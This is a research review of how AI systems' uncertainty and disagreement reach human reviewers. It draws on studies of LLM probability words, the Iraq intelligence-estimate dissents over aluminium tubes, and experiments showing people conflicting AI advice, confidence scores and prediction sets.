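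Newer models follow the human pattern more closely but not exactly. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, what probability each of 11 terms expresses. On average, the models put the terms in the same order as people. They tended to assign higher values than people did, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for the models and 37% for people. People's average values for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to about 96%.

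A reader may therefore underestimate the risk when a model calls an error "unlikely". Petridis and colleagues suspected that the upward shift was larger for negative words like this one, but their evidence was weak. They tested the words out of context, so the results do not show exactly what a model means by "unlikely" in a report on a particular claim.

The researchers then checked whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave it a probability as a number, asked for a matching word, and later asked what number that word represents. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 15 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Four small models were off by more than 26 points, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A developer who uses a cheap model to summarise stronger models' views could lose most of the information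 in their probabilities.

A summarising model's own opinion can also distort its summary. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models assign a higher probability to the same expression when they believe the statement it qualifies, an effect much larger than in people. A model that agrees with the majority might therefore understate a dissenter's confidence.

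A model's probability words can still be informative when they don't match human usage, if the model uses them consistently, as *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) points out. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to include hedges in their answers to tests of mathematics, science and medicine. They compiled the average human meaning of 115 expressions and used it to convert the hedges into numbers.

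The resulting confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where the scores did worse than chance because wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones.

Duan and colleagues address this by learning each word's value from the model's track record. If a model's answers marked "likely" are right 90% of the time, the word should count as 90% for that model, whatever people usually mean by it. This worked better than other methods that use a single answer, and about as well as methods that need several answers. A developer could print the learned figure beside the word, but would need to recheck it whenever the model or the type of task changed.

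### What clearer wording should do for reviewers

Putting a number beside each probability word should help reviewers understand how much doubt an AI system is expressing, but experiments have not yet shown that it improves their decisions. The experiments on format measured whether readers correctly understood the intended probability. The one that recorded decisions about action used scenarios without a right answer, so it could not show whether those decisions were better.

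Numbers should help most where reviewers can compare them with a clear threshold. By Lijo's calculation, for example, checking a financial brief saves time only if the chance of an error is above 4.5%. A reviewer who reads "an error is very unlikely" cannot tell whether the chance is 3% or 10%. With the number, the reviewer would accept the brief at 3% and check it at 10%.

Clearer wording should make reviewers' overrides follow the stated probabilities more closely. But reviewers will catch more errors without rejecting more good answers only if those probabilities are lower when the AI is wrong.

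## The record of dissenting footnotes in US intelligence estimates

A clearly worded doubt helps only if it reaches the person deciding. Experimenters learn little about whether it would when they hand the doubt straight to the participant. The joint estimates of US intelligence agencies offer a more realistic test, because they have included dissents since the early 1950s. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, investigators traced one set of dissents from the analysts who wrote them to the officials who were supposed to read them.

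### How an agency dissents

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most formal joint judgement that US agencies produce. Analysts write a draft, the agencies comment on it, and their representatives review it together. An agency that cannot accept a passage may write its own dissent, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study* (2005), the Iraq chapter of a presidential inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. Other agencies may join the dissent before the agency heads approve the text.

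The law allows more discretion than this practice suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) explains that an estimate must include "alternate views held by elements of the intelligence community" only when the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, considers it appropriate. The conclusions remain the official position of the Director of National Intelligence even when an estimate includes dissents.

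An estimate normally takes several months. The one on Iraq took about three weeks in September 2002, because Congress wanted it before voting on whether to authorise war. The agencies' representatives held one very long meeting instead of several rounds of meetings.

### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001, US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it at high speed. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes would make poor centrifuges and were more likely to be bodies for small artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Department of Energy.

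By October 2002, the agencies had taken positions on the tubes and on whether Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The last row of the table gives the findings of the Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the invasion.

| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Had Iraq restarted its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, Defense Intelligence Agency and two others | Yes | Yes |
| Energy | Probably not | Yes |
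| State | Probably not | At most, a limited effort |
| Iraq Survey Group | No evidence of it | No |

State was the only agency to dissent from the judgment that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. But as the WMD Commission points out, the other agencies had incompatible reasons for accepting it. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that judgment without the evidence of the aluminium tubes, while Energy rejected that evidence and relied on the rest. Someone who trusted Energy about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would have found the case unproven, but the phrase "most agencies believe" hid this.

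The reasons for Energy's compromise were also weak. The department relied partly on reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa, which investigators later traced to forged documents. An Energy analyst told the commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

The commission also criticised the process for giving every agency an equal vote regardless of expertise. Weighting the votes might not have helped much, because the Army's specialists in conventional weapons backed the CIA. They called rocket use "highly unlikely" without knowing that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions as those in Iraq's existing rockets, a match Energy had published in August 2001. A reader would have learned more from that fact than from any count of agencies. In September 2002, a CIA officer suggested obtaining the specifications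 of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused because it had already judged that the tubes were for centrifuges.

### What reached the readers

The classified estimate was about 90 pages long. According to *What Bush Was Told About Iraq* (Waas, 2006), administration officials later said that many details of State's dissent were in a text box far from the main text, and that President Bush would not have read the full document.

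The president did receive a one-page summary, according to which most agencies linked the tubes to uranium enrichment, but State and Energy thought they were more likely for conventional weapons. Several senior officials told Waas that George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, handed Bush the page and that Bush read it in front of him. Tenet also said in a statement to The New York Times that the agencies had shared "alternative views" on the tubes with the administration.

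Less than a week after receiving the summary, Bush cited the tubes in a speech as part of the evidence for a nuclear programme, without mentioning the disagreement. In July 2003, Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, said that nobody had told the president of any doubts about the underlying intelligence. If Waas's account is right, the dissent reached its most important reader and had no visible effect on him. It did have some effect on Colin Powell, the secretary of state, whose own department was one of the dissenters. He mentioned the disagreement in a speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

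The public learned even less. The CIA released an unclassified version of the estimate a week before Congress voted. The Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) compares that version with the declassified parts of the original. The public version omitted the dissents by State, Energy and the Air Force. Where agencies had disagreed, it referred to what "most analysts" believed and explained only once why others did not. The editors also removed a box of confidence levels and cut "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings, which turned estimates into statements of fact. Some other cuts made it less alarming.

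Investigators disagree about how this happened. The WMD Commission blames a muddled process, in which officials began the public paper in May 2002 at the White House's request and later tried to reconcile it with the classified estimate. *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* (Prados, 2008) takes a July 2002 draft of the public paper as a sign that the intelligence conformed to a case the administration was already making. The commission found no evidence that analysts had changed a judgement under political pressure. Both accounts could be partly right, because officials can decide on a policy early without telling any analyst what to write.

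Members of Congress could read the classified version, but few did. In 2007, 22 senators who had voted on the war said they had read it, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. The offices of 38 others said the senator had not read it all or could not recall. The true number of readers may be lower than 22, since senators had a reason to exaggerate. Congressional aides who looked after the classified copies had earlier said no more than six senators read past the summary.

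At least one reader, Bob Graham, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, cited the dissents as a reason for voting against the Iraq war, according to PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book*. The Senate authorised the war by 77 votes to 23.

### Why footnotes are rare and short

Robert Carlin, a CIA analyst who then spent 13 years as a division chief in the State Department's intelligence bureau, was not surprised that dissents had so little influence. In *Spooks and the Art of the Dissenting Footnote* (2005), he writes that analysts rarely agree, yet dissents are scarce because their superiors hesitate to challenge a joint estimate. Some agencies stay silent and hope State will object for them. Lack of space often reduces a dissent to "No, not X", without reasons. Sometimes the drafters quietly change the main text so that a footnote looks pointless, although the dispute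 remains. Carlin says that nobody expects a footnote to change anyone's mind, and that agencies write them for the record and to keep the analysis honest.

If Carlin is right, the absence of a footnote is poor evidence of agreement. The Iraq estimate put the country's chemical weapons stockpile at 100 to 500 tonnes, but two Army analysts believed that their centre still put it at 10 to 100. The estimate included no dissent on the figure, so a reader could not have known that anyone had wanted a lower one. The WMD Commission rejected the analysts' allegation that an official had deliberately left out their view. It found that the Defense Intelligence Agency, which represented the centre, had several chances to add a footnote but chose to accept wording it considered cautious enough.

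The commission's report called on agencies to review dissenting views fully and pass them up the chain of command, according to The Washington Times (2005). It argued that leaders need to know when the agency with the most expertise disagrees and when agencies agree for different reasons. Carlin replied that the idea of flagging disagreement "pops up now and again" but rarely seems to work.

The two positions are compatible, because the commission was describing what a decision maker needs and Carlin what agencies tend to produce. Longer dissents would give dissenters room to explain their reasons, but would not make a nervous superior more willing to sign one.

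Besides the requirement to use structured techniques, there were other reforms by 2007. Agency heads had to submit formal assessments of the sources behind an estimate's critical judgements, and estimates included a box explaining phrases such as "we judge" and the levels of confidence. The Congressional Research Service describes these changes but gives no evidence that they made leaders weigh dissent differently. Such reforms also may not last. Marchio, in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), argues that many measures adopted after 2004 began as experiments in the 1970s, which the agencies dropped and later had to rediscover.

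### Whether the dissenters were usually right

People remember the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes because Iraq turned out to have no nuclear programme, so that case alone doesn't show that dissenters are usually right. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented in the 1990s, when the CIA concluded that China was selling M-11 missiles to Pakistan, and according to Washington Monthly the CIA was right. The magazine still considers the bureau's overall record impressive. It quotes Richard Clarke, a former counterterrorism adviser who had once been a senior official at the bureau, as saying that it had the best record of any intelligence analysis organisation. He was giving an opinion, not a count of correct judgements.

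Dissents can also reflect an agency's interests. In the late 1950s, the Air Force wanted a large fleet of B-52 bombers, and it dissented from estimates that the Soviet Union would expand its heavy bomber force only modestly. The Air Force may well have believed its dissent, but readers had reason to discount it.

There seems to be no published count of how often dissenters proved right. Abbot Smith, a CIA official who helped produce the estimates, explained in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969) why such a count is difficult. By then the agencies had issued 1,200 to 1,500 estimates, containing at least 25,000 judgements. Most of these judgements were so easy that a high score would mean little, and many were impossible to check. An estimate might predict how a country would respond to an American action that never took place, or prompt the government to prevent the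 event it predicted.

Probabilities make disputes even harder to settle. Smith takes "probable" to mean a chance of about 60% or 65%. Suppose an estimate gives an event a 65% chance and a footnote gives it 35%. If the event happens, that outcome favours the estimate over the footnote by only 65 to 35, or less than two to one. Even if 65% were the correct figure every time, it would take an average of about 16 separate disputes like this for the outcomes to favour the estimates by 20 to 1.

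It can also be hard to tell from later events whether a dissent was right. In January 2003, the agencies thought Saddam Hussein was unlikely to attack the United States unless his regime was about to fall or he wanted revenge. Only the State Department thought a clandestine attack was unlikely even if the regime was about to fall. The regime fell that April and no such attack came, which is consistent with State's view. But because Iraq lacked the weapons the agencies had feared, this is weak evidence about who had read Saddam's intentions correctly.

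In one systematic check between 1955 and 1962, officials compared more than 200 estimates with later events. They judged most of the main conclusions sound but published no percentages, and Marchio notes that the agencies eventually abandoned the effort.

Even a full count of who won past disputes would not show whether disputed claims are wrong more often than undisputed ones. In the Iraq estimate, a disputed claim and an undisputed one were both wrong. The agencies had only "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and State dissented. They had "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and State also believed this. A reader who trusted the footnotes and confidence levels would have questioned the nuclear claim but accepted the biological one.

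The agencies agreed about biological weapons largely because they relied on the same man, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball who had made up his story. The WMD Commission adds that Western intelligence services appeared unanimous about Iraq partly because they had shared so much intelligence with one another. AI models' errors are also correlated, which makes agreement among them weak evidence.

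### What to expect from AI dissent reports

An AI dissent report will probably change few decisions if summaries drop the dissent, if the dissent gives no reasons, or if the reader has already decided. Summaries are a particular danger because developers often use one model to condense the work of others, and each summary could turn "two of five models disagree, citing an exclusion clause" into "most models agree". A developer can test for this by planting a known dissent and checking for it in every summary, including the one the reviewer sees.

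AI dissent reports should include the reasons for a disagreement. An official who learned only that two agencies disagreed about Iraq's aluminum tubes had to choose which agency to trust, while one who saw that the tubes' dimensions matched those of Iraqi rockets could have asked the CIA to explain the match. Reports should also show when models reach the same answer for incompatible reasons, because a vote on the final answer would hide this.

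The evidence about timing is weaker. Nobody knows what Bush or the Senate would have decided without the dissents or with more prominent ones, and Graham might have opposed the war anyway. But an internal CIA review quoted by the Congressional Research Service found that estimates had rarely carried great weight in policy and that officials often used them to promote their own agendas, which is another reason to show a dissent early.

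The footnotes were weak partly because dissent could embarrass an analyst's superior. This should not be a problem for a panel of AI models, which can report every disagreement without waiting for another agency to object. Too many dissents are a more likely problem. Carlin remarks that a single footnote may look regal but a series of them begins to look whiny. Reviewers might similarly come to ignore a model that objects often, even if its objections are good.

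## Experiments that show reviewers disagreement among AI systems

Several teams have run controlled experiments in which some people saw conflicting AI advice and others did not, on cases where the researchers knew the right answer. Most participants were members of the public doing short online tasks for pay, so the results may not hold for trained reviewers.

### A rival explanation

People are poor at telling real hotel reviews from fakes. In earlier research by Lai and Tan, they were right at most 62% of the time, against about 87% for a simple text classifier. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, used the same kind of classifier to advise 178 people on 20 reviews. They compared four displays:

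- the classifier's prediction alone
- the prediction with the words in the review that supported it
- the prediction and its supporting words, plus a second model's opposite prediction with its own supporting words
- the prediction with words for and against it, all picked out by the first classifier

The classifier was wrong on 8 of the 20 reviews. People who saw the second model's rival explanation followed these wrong predictions significantly less often than people who saw only the supporting words. They also did so less often than people who saw one model's evidence for and against. An opposing verdict from another model therefore seems to have mattered, since the benefit didn't come simply from having more to read or seeing contrary evidence.

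Reingold and colleagues measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. If it stayed level, participants must have rejected about one more correct prediction for each extra error they caught. They probably caught more errors by doubting the classifier in general, and those who saw the rival explanation also reported the least trust in the classifier.

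All 20 reviews came from the roughly 10% on which the two models disagreed, so the rival explanation accompanied both right and wrong predictions. These participants therefore couldn't use its presence to decide which predictions to reject, and could do little better than doubt the predictions in general.

### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) counted both the good advice that people rejected and the bad advice they followed. Their participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI model that was right about 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw the verdict of another person who had judged the review without the AI's help.

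Lu and colleagues chose these peers by how often they agreed with the AI. When the peers mostly agreed with it, second opinions cut over-reliance by 12 percentage points and raised under-reliance by 6. Because the AI was right three times in four, this amounts to about 30 more errors caught and 46 more right answers rejected per 1,000 decisions. The change in accuracy was not statistically significant. On these figures, second opinions would be worth having if missing an error were more than about one and a half times as harmful as rejecting a right answer.

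The peers also differed in accuracy. The table, calculated from the paper's figures, compares how informative the peers' disagreement was with how people reacted to it. Without a second opinion, a typical participant followed the AI on 87% of the reviews it got right and 79% of those it got wrong.

| | Peers who mostly agreed with the AI | Peers who agreed half the time | Peers who mostly disagreed |
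|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 77% | 50% | 30% |
| Peers' own accuracy | 72% | 52% | 42% |
| Chance of an AI error when a peer agreed | 20% | 23% | 22% |
| Chance of an AI error when a peer disagreed | 43% | 27% | 26% |
| Participant followed the AI despite a peer's disagreement, AI right | 67% | 72% | 73% |
| Participant followed the AI despite a peer's disagreement, AI wrong | 55% | 59% | 49% |

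Disagreement from peers who mostly agreed with the AI was a useful warning, since the chance of an AI error rose from 25% to 43% when they disagreed. Disagreement from the other peers was almost no indication of an error, and those who disagreed most were less accurate than a coin toss. Yet participants relied substantially less on the AI whichever peers disagreed. They had little basis for telling good peers from bad because they saw only the peers' verdicts, not their reasons.

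They probably didn't study the film reviews closely either. The median participant finished the first experiment in 176 seconds, far too little time to read 20 texts of nearly 300 words each. Someone working that fast is likely to use other people's verdicts as a shortcut, but a careful reviewer might use them differently.

In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinions came from a person and told others that the same opinions came from another AI model. The label made no detectable difference. People may therefore react to an AI system's dissent much as they do to a person's, at least when the dissent is a one-word verdict. In two of the four versions, participants were significantly less accurate than people who saw no second opinion.

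A third experiment, with 336 people, let participants request a second opinion by pressing a button. Only about a third of those with the button used it. They used it slightly more often when the AI was wrong, for example on 51% of wrong answers and 47% of right ones when the peers mostly agreed with the AI. This may be because people have some sense of when they need help, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

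Lu and colleagues then matched 31 people who had requested opinions from these mostly agreeing peers with similar people who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, with no significant rise in under-reliance. This is the paper's most encouraging result, but the evidence for it is among the weakest, because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and people who choose to ask for help may differ from their matches in ways that a questionnaire misses. Requests brought no such clear benefit when the peers mostly disagreed with the AI, and under-reliance rose across everyone who had the button.

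### Panels of three and five advisers

A panel of several AIs can show whether a dissenter is alone, which a single second opinion can't. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports experiments in which 348 people worked with AI panels. Each participant made 50 predictions from short profiles of real people. Depending on the task, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again.

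Participants gave a first answer, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers in turn, and then gave a final answer. The advisers were small decision-tree models with explanations written by GPT-4o, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

Before seeing any advice, participants were correct about 64% of the time. On the income task, final accuracy averaged 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median final accuracy was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. Panel size did not significantly affect accuracy on the reoffending task, and accuracy with five advisers was not significantly higher than with one on any task.

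The panel's influence is clearest in cases where the participant's first answer differed from the majority's. The table shows how often participants in these cases switched to the majority's answer when they had three advisers.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right, panel unanimous | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Majority right, panel split 2 to 1 | 46% | 31% | 37% |
| Majority wrong, panel unanimous | 79% | 58% | 68% |
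| Majority wrong, panel split 2 to 1 | 40% | 25% | 35% |

People switched roughly twice as often when the panel was unanimous as when it was split. This was generally sensible, because unanimous panels were usually right. But for any given vote split, people switched to a wrong majority about as often as to a right one. They used the vote to decide how far to trust the panel and added little of their own judgement about the case. These figures are averages across participants, some of whom had few such cases, so small differences in the table mean little.

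On the income task, people who had the right answer gave it up 79% of the time when all three advisers had the wrong one. When one adviser dissented, they gave it up 40% of the time.

With five advisers, a single dissenter also reduced switching on two of the three tasks, from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. A lone dissenter can help people keep a right answer, but can also make them more likely to keep a wrong one. On the reoffending task, when the participant's first answer was wrong and the majority was right, participants accepted the correction 68% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 35% of the time if one adviser dissented.

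When five advisers split 3 to 2, participants' final answers were no better than their first ones on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion and overload. Confidence fell after such splits on two of the tasks, and some participants wrote that disagreement had confused them. But people with five advisers rated the advice no more confusing overall than people with one did.

Close votes may also reflect hard cases. If advisers err independently, a 3–2 vote provides exactly as much evidence as a 2–1 vote, and answers did improve after 2–1 votes. But these advisers all learned from the same 500 examples, so a 3–2 split may mark a case that those examples do not settle. If so, no way of presenting the votes would have helped much.

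The researchers also gave the advisers in some three-adviser panels photographs, names and a conversational tone. This did not change accuracy or how much people relied on the advice.

### When agreement carries no information

Unanimous advice was more likely to be accurate in those panels, so people were partly right to follow it. Mishra and colleagues removed the link between unanimity and accuracy. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, which gave 3,840 decisions. GPT-5.1 assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications, and once from both together. All participants saw the overall verdict, and half also saw the separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications.

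The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right on exactly 75% of cars whose separate verdicts agreed and exactly 75% of those whose verdicts conflicted. Whether the separate verdicts agreed was therefore unrelated to whether the AI was right. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

| | Verdicts agreed, hidden | Verdicts agreed, shown | Verdicts conflicted, hidden | Verdicts conflicted, shown |
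|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Final accuracy | 62.5% | 66.3% | 63.2% | 63.7% |

When the verdicts agreed, showing them raised accuracy by nearly four points but cut by a third the share of errors that people caught. Participants became more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Their sensitivity, *d′*, was about 0.23 when the verdicts were hidden and 0.17 when they were visible.

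Mishra and colleagues predicted that the separate verdicts would help most when they conflicted, but showing a conflict changed almost nothing. The AI was just as reliable on the disputed cars, so a perfectly rational participant would have ignored the conflict too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people overlook disagreement, nor can it show what they would do if disagreement predicted errors, as it often does among leading language models.

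Participants also received no feedback that could teach them what a conflict meant, and the researchers did not record whether anyone looked at the separate verdicts. The verdicts based on photographs tended to be "reasonable", so participants may have seen a conflict as a routine difference between two kinds of evidence.

The result for agreement is harder to dismiss, because people acted on agreement even though it was just as uninformative. The main weakness is that the AI was wrong about only eight cars whose verdicts agreed and eight whose verdicts conflicted, so the fall from 37.5% to 25.0% comes from many people judging the same few listings. Different cars might have produced a larger or smaller effect.

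With either display, participants also scored well below the 75% they would have scored by accepting every verdict. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and incorrect advice in only 9.7%.

### Contradictions in one model's answers

A user can also see one model contradict itself. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) tested showing people several responses from a single model. Showing several responses instead of one had no significant effect on how trustworthy or reliable people thought the system was. In interviews, participants said that several responses let them cross-check the model, but some saw conflicting answers as evidence of broad knowledge. That may be reasonable for advice on a matter of taste, but a reviewer checking a factual answer should take a contradiction as a reason to look further.

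People reacted more strongly in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025). Participants answered questions with help from an assistant called Theta, whose responses were sometimes inconsistent. They agreed with Theta's answer 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it was not. Agreement with inconsistent responses was 57% among people who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines.

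Those figures don't separate right answers from wrong ones. An earlier experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, which Mishra and colleagues cite, found that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on incorrect answers. A useful dissent report should have the same effect. A contradiction within an explanation may help more than a conflict between two verdicts because the reader can see which statements conflict and check them.

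### AI devil's advocates in groups

In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers had a language model play devil's advocate in group discussions where one member was junior to the others. One junior member said in an interview that the AI made dissent less lonely: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But juniors described its influence on the decision as subtle and questioned whether it was worth the mental effort. The paper hypothesizes that moderate challenge improves decisions while too much overloads the group.

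Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, compared two versions of an AI that posts counterarguments in group discussions, in a study of 96 people in 24 groups. Each group had three members playing senior staff and one playing a junior, and discussed questions such as whom to promote. In one version, the AI posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a question. The other version also let the junior member send the AI a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own.

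The AI's own counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and participants more satisfied. Passing on the junior's objections led juniors to participate more but left them less satisfied and feeling less safe about speaking up. Lee and colleagues had expected anonymity to protect the juniors.

The hidden authorship might also make the objections less useful to the group, because senior members could not tell a colleague's real doubt from an objection that the AI posted on schedule. A dissent report that mixed models' actual disagreements with objections written on request would have the same problem. Lee and colleagues studied participation, safety, satisfaction and workload, not whether groups made better decisions, so their results provide little evidence about catching errors.

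### Why the results differ

People reacted to conflicting verdicts in most of these experiments, but their reaction depended only weakly on how informative the conflict was. Lu and colleagues' participants relied less on the AI whether the dissenting peer was right 72% of the time or 42%. Unanimity made people more likely to follow the AI both in Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, where it was a sign of accuracy, and in the used-car experiment, where it was not. The same display can therefore improve decisions with one set of models and worsen them with another, even if reviewers behave identically.

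Reviewers might do better if the report included how often the main answer had been wrong when the models disagreed. For example, it could state that the main answer has been wrong 25% of the time when these two models disagree and 5% of the time when they agree. Mishra and colleagues suggest testing this kind of statement. The error rate when models agree is as important as the rate when they disagree, because people seem to think agreement is more reliable than it is. No experiment described here both showed reviewers informative disagreement and told them plainly how informative it was.

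Explanations matter too, but they have to address the dispute. In the used-car experiment, half the participants received written reasons, but the reasons for each verdict covered only the photographs or only the specifications. Mishra and colleagues also barred the overall explanation from using language that would reveal a conflict. Reasons raised adherence to right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice. It might be more useful to tell buyers that the specifications suggest a fair price but the photographs show rust, so they can weigh one against the other.

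Mishra and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues in which people and an AI system gave opinions on separate aspects of a decision and then discussed where they differed. People relied on the AI more appropriately than they did with a conventional explanation. Such discussion takes more time than reading a verdict, and a fluent model could argue for a wrong answer as readily as for a right one.

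Letting reviewers request dissent might spare them objections to answers they already have good reason to accept. This approach depends on reviewers knowing when they need help, and the film-review experiment found only weak evidence that they do. The errors that most need a second opinion may look so convincing that nobody requests one.

The source of a dissent seems to affect how people respond to it. In the hotel-review experiment, a second model's opposing case reduced over-reliance more than contrary evidence from the first model did. But Yousif, Aboody and Keil found in 2019 that people treat agreement between sources that aren't independent as independent confirmation, even after being told that only independent support should count. The two partial verdicts on each car came from the same model, which could repeat a mistaken assumption in both. Labeling them "same model" may therefore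 not be enough to make people discount their agreement.

Tsuchiya and Baba cite an experiment in which people did not treat agreement among AI agents as a sign of reliability. The experiment used questions about social issues that had no right answer. People may give consensus more weight when they are trying to be correct, as reviewers of an AI system's work are.

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement cannot persuade reviewers. This would remove the explicit reassurance, but reviewers might still learn that no warning means the systems agree. An experiment to test this would have to run long enough for reviewers to learn the pattern and include enough unanimous errors to measure the effect.

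## Experiments that show reviewers an AI system's uncertainty

When an AI system expresses doubt, reviewers may reject more answers in general, as they often do when they see conflicting verdicts. They also have to work out how a given amount of doubt should affect their decisions.

### What the reviewer has to do with each display

Developers get a confidence score, such as 70%, by asking the model or by reading the probabilities it assigns to its possible outputs. The reviewer then needs a threshold for rejecting answers. Suppose the score is well calibrated and accepting a wrong answer does *r* times as much harm as rejecting a correct one. A reviewer who knows nothing else about the case should then reject any answer with a score below *r*/(1 + *r*). That is 50% if the two mistakes are equally harmful, and 75% if accepting a wrong answer is three times as harmful. If every score is above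 the threshold, this reviewer should accept every answer, and the scores cannot improve any decision.

A hedge puts the doubt into the answer, as in "I'm not sure, but the policy covers this damage". Reviewers can hardly miss it, but they have to guess how much doubt it expresses. If the system gives a range, such as a repair cost of £4,000 to £9,000, reviewers have to check whether both ends lead to the same decision. A clerk with an approval limit of £10,000 can approve the repair, while one with a limit of £5,000 needs to find out more.

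A prediction set lists several possible answers. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) gives the example of a system that narrows a patient's disease down to B or D at 95% confidence. Conformal prediction, the method behind it, makes the lists just long enough to include the right answer in 95% of cases overall, and higher confidence requires longer lists.

A doctor shown a prediction set containing B and D still has to choose between them. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) models two extreme users: an expert who recognises the right answer whenever the set contains it, and someone who picks from the set at random. If sets of two include the right answer 95% of the time, the expert is right in 95% of cases and the guesser in 47.5%. Real doctors fall somewhere in between. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) cites three trials that found prediction sets useful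 to human decision-makers (Straitouri et al., 2023; Cresswell et al., 2024; Zhang et al., 2024). It adds that conformal methods have had less practical impact than their technical progress would suggest.

### Learning what a score means

People can learn to correct for a misleading confidence score if they find out quickly when they were wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots. Participants then saw an AI system's claim about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence, and judged whether the claim was right. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the confidence scores related to the answers marked correct. After each of the 50 judgements, they immediately saw whether their judgement was marked correct and how their bonus had changed.

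| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, first 10 trials | Correct judgements, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants corrected almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence, but reversed scores were much harder to correct for. Among participants who saw reversed scores, 44% were still at or below 60% accuracy in the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

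The scores in this experiment were unusually informative, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of the claims correctly. They also fell well below 50%, which should be rare on real yes-or-no questions because a system with 20% confidence in "yes" would normally answer "no".

Working reviewers are also unlikely to get such complete feedback. A clerk may hear from an angry customer after wrongly rejecting a claim, but may hear nothing after wrongly approving one unless an auditor checks it. The clerk then learns about wrong rejections more often than wrong approvals, perhaps months after the decision. A team could partly make up for this by mixing cases with known answers into reviewers' work and telling them immediately whether they were right.

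*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgement followed the confidence the AI expressed, even after the AI was no longer involved. Real-time feedback only partly reduced this effect. A team that wants independent estimates from its reviewers should therefore collect them before showing the AI's score.

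### Confidence and effort in fact-checking

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested confidence scores by asking 1,501 people to judge 30 statements each as true or false. The researchers calibrated GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that each statement was true and showed them to participants. Participants could search the web, earned money for accuracy and saw the right answer after every statement.

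Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have scored by always following the AI, because their gains on some cases happened to offset their losses on others. When the AI put the probability at 57%, they were right about 64% of the time, compared with 57% from following it. They did worse than the AI when it was more confident, with a probability below 33% or above 69%.

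Participants gave too little weight to the AI's confident predictions, even when they received feedback after every case. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to participants' overconfidence in their own findings or beliefs, rather than to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

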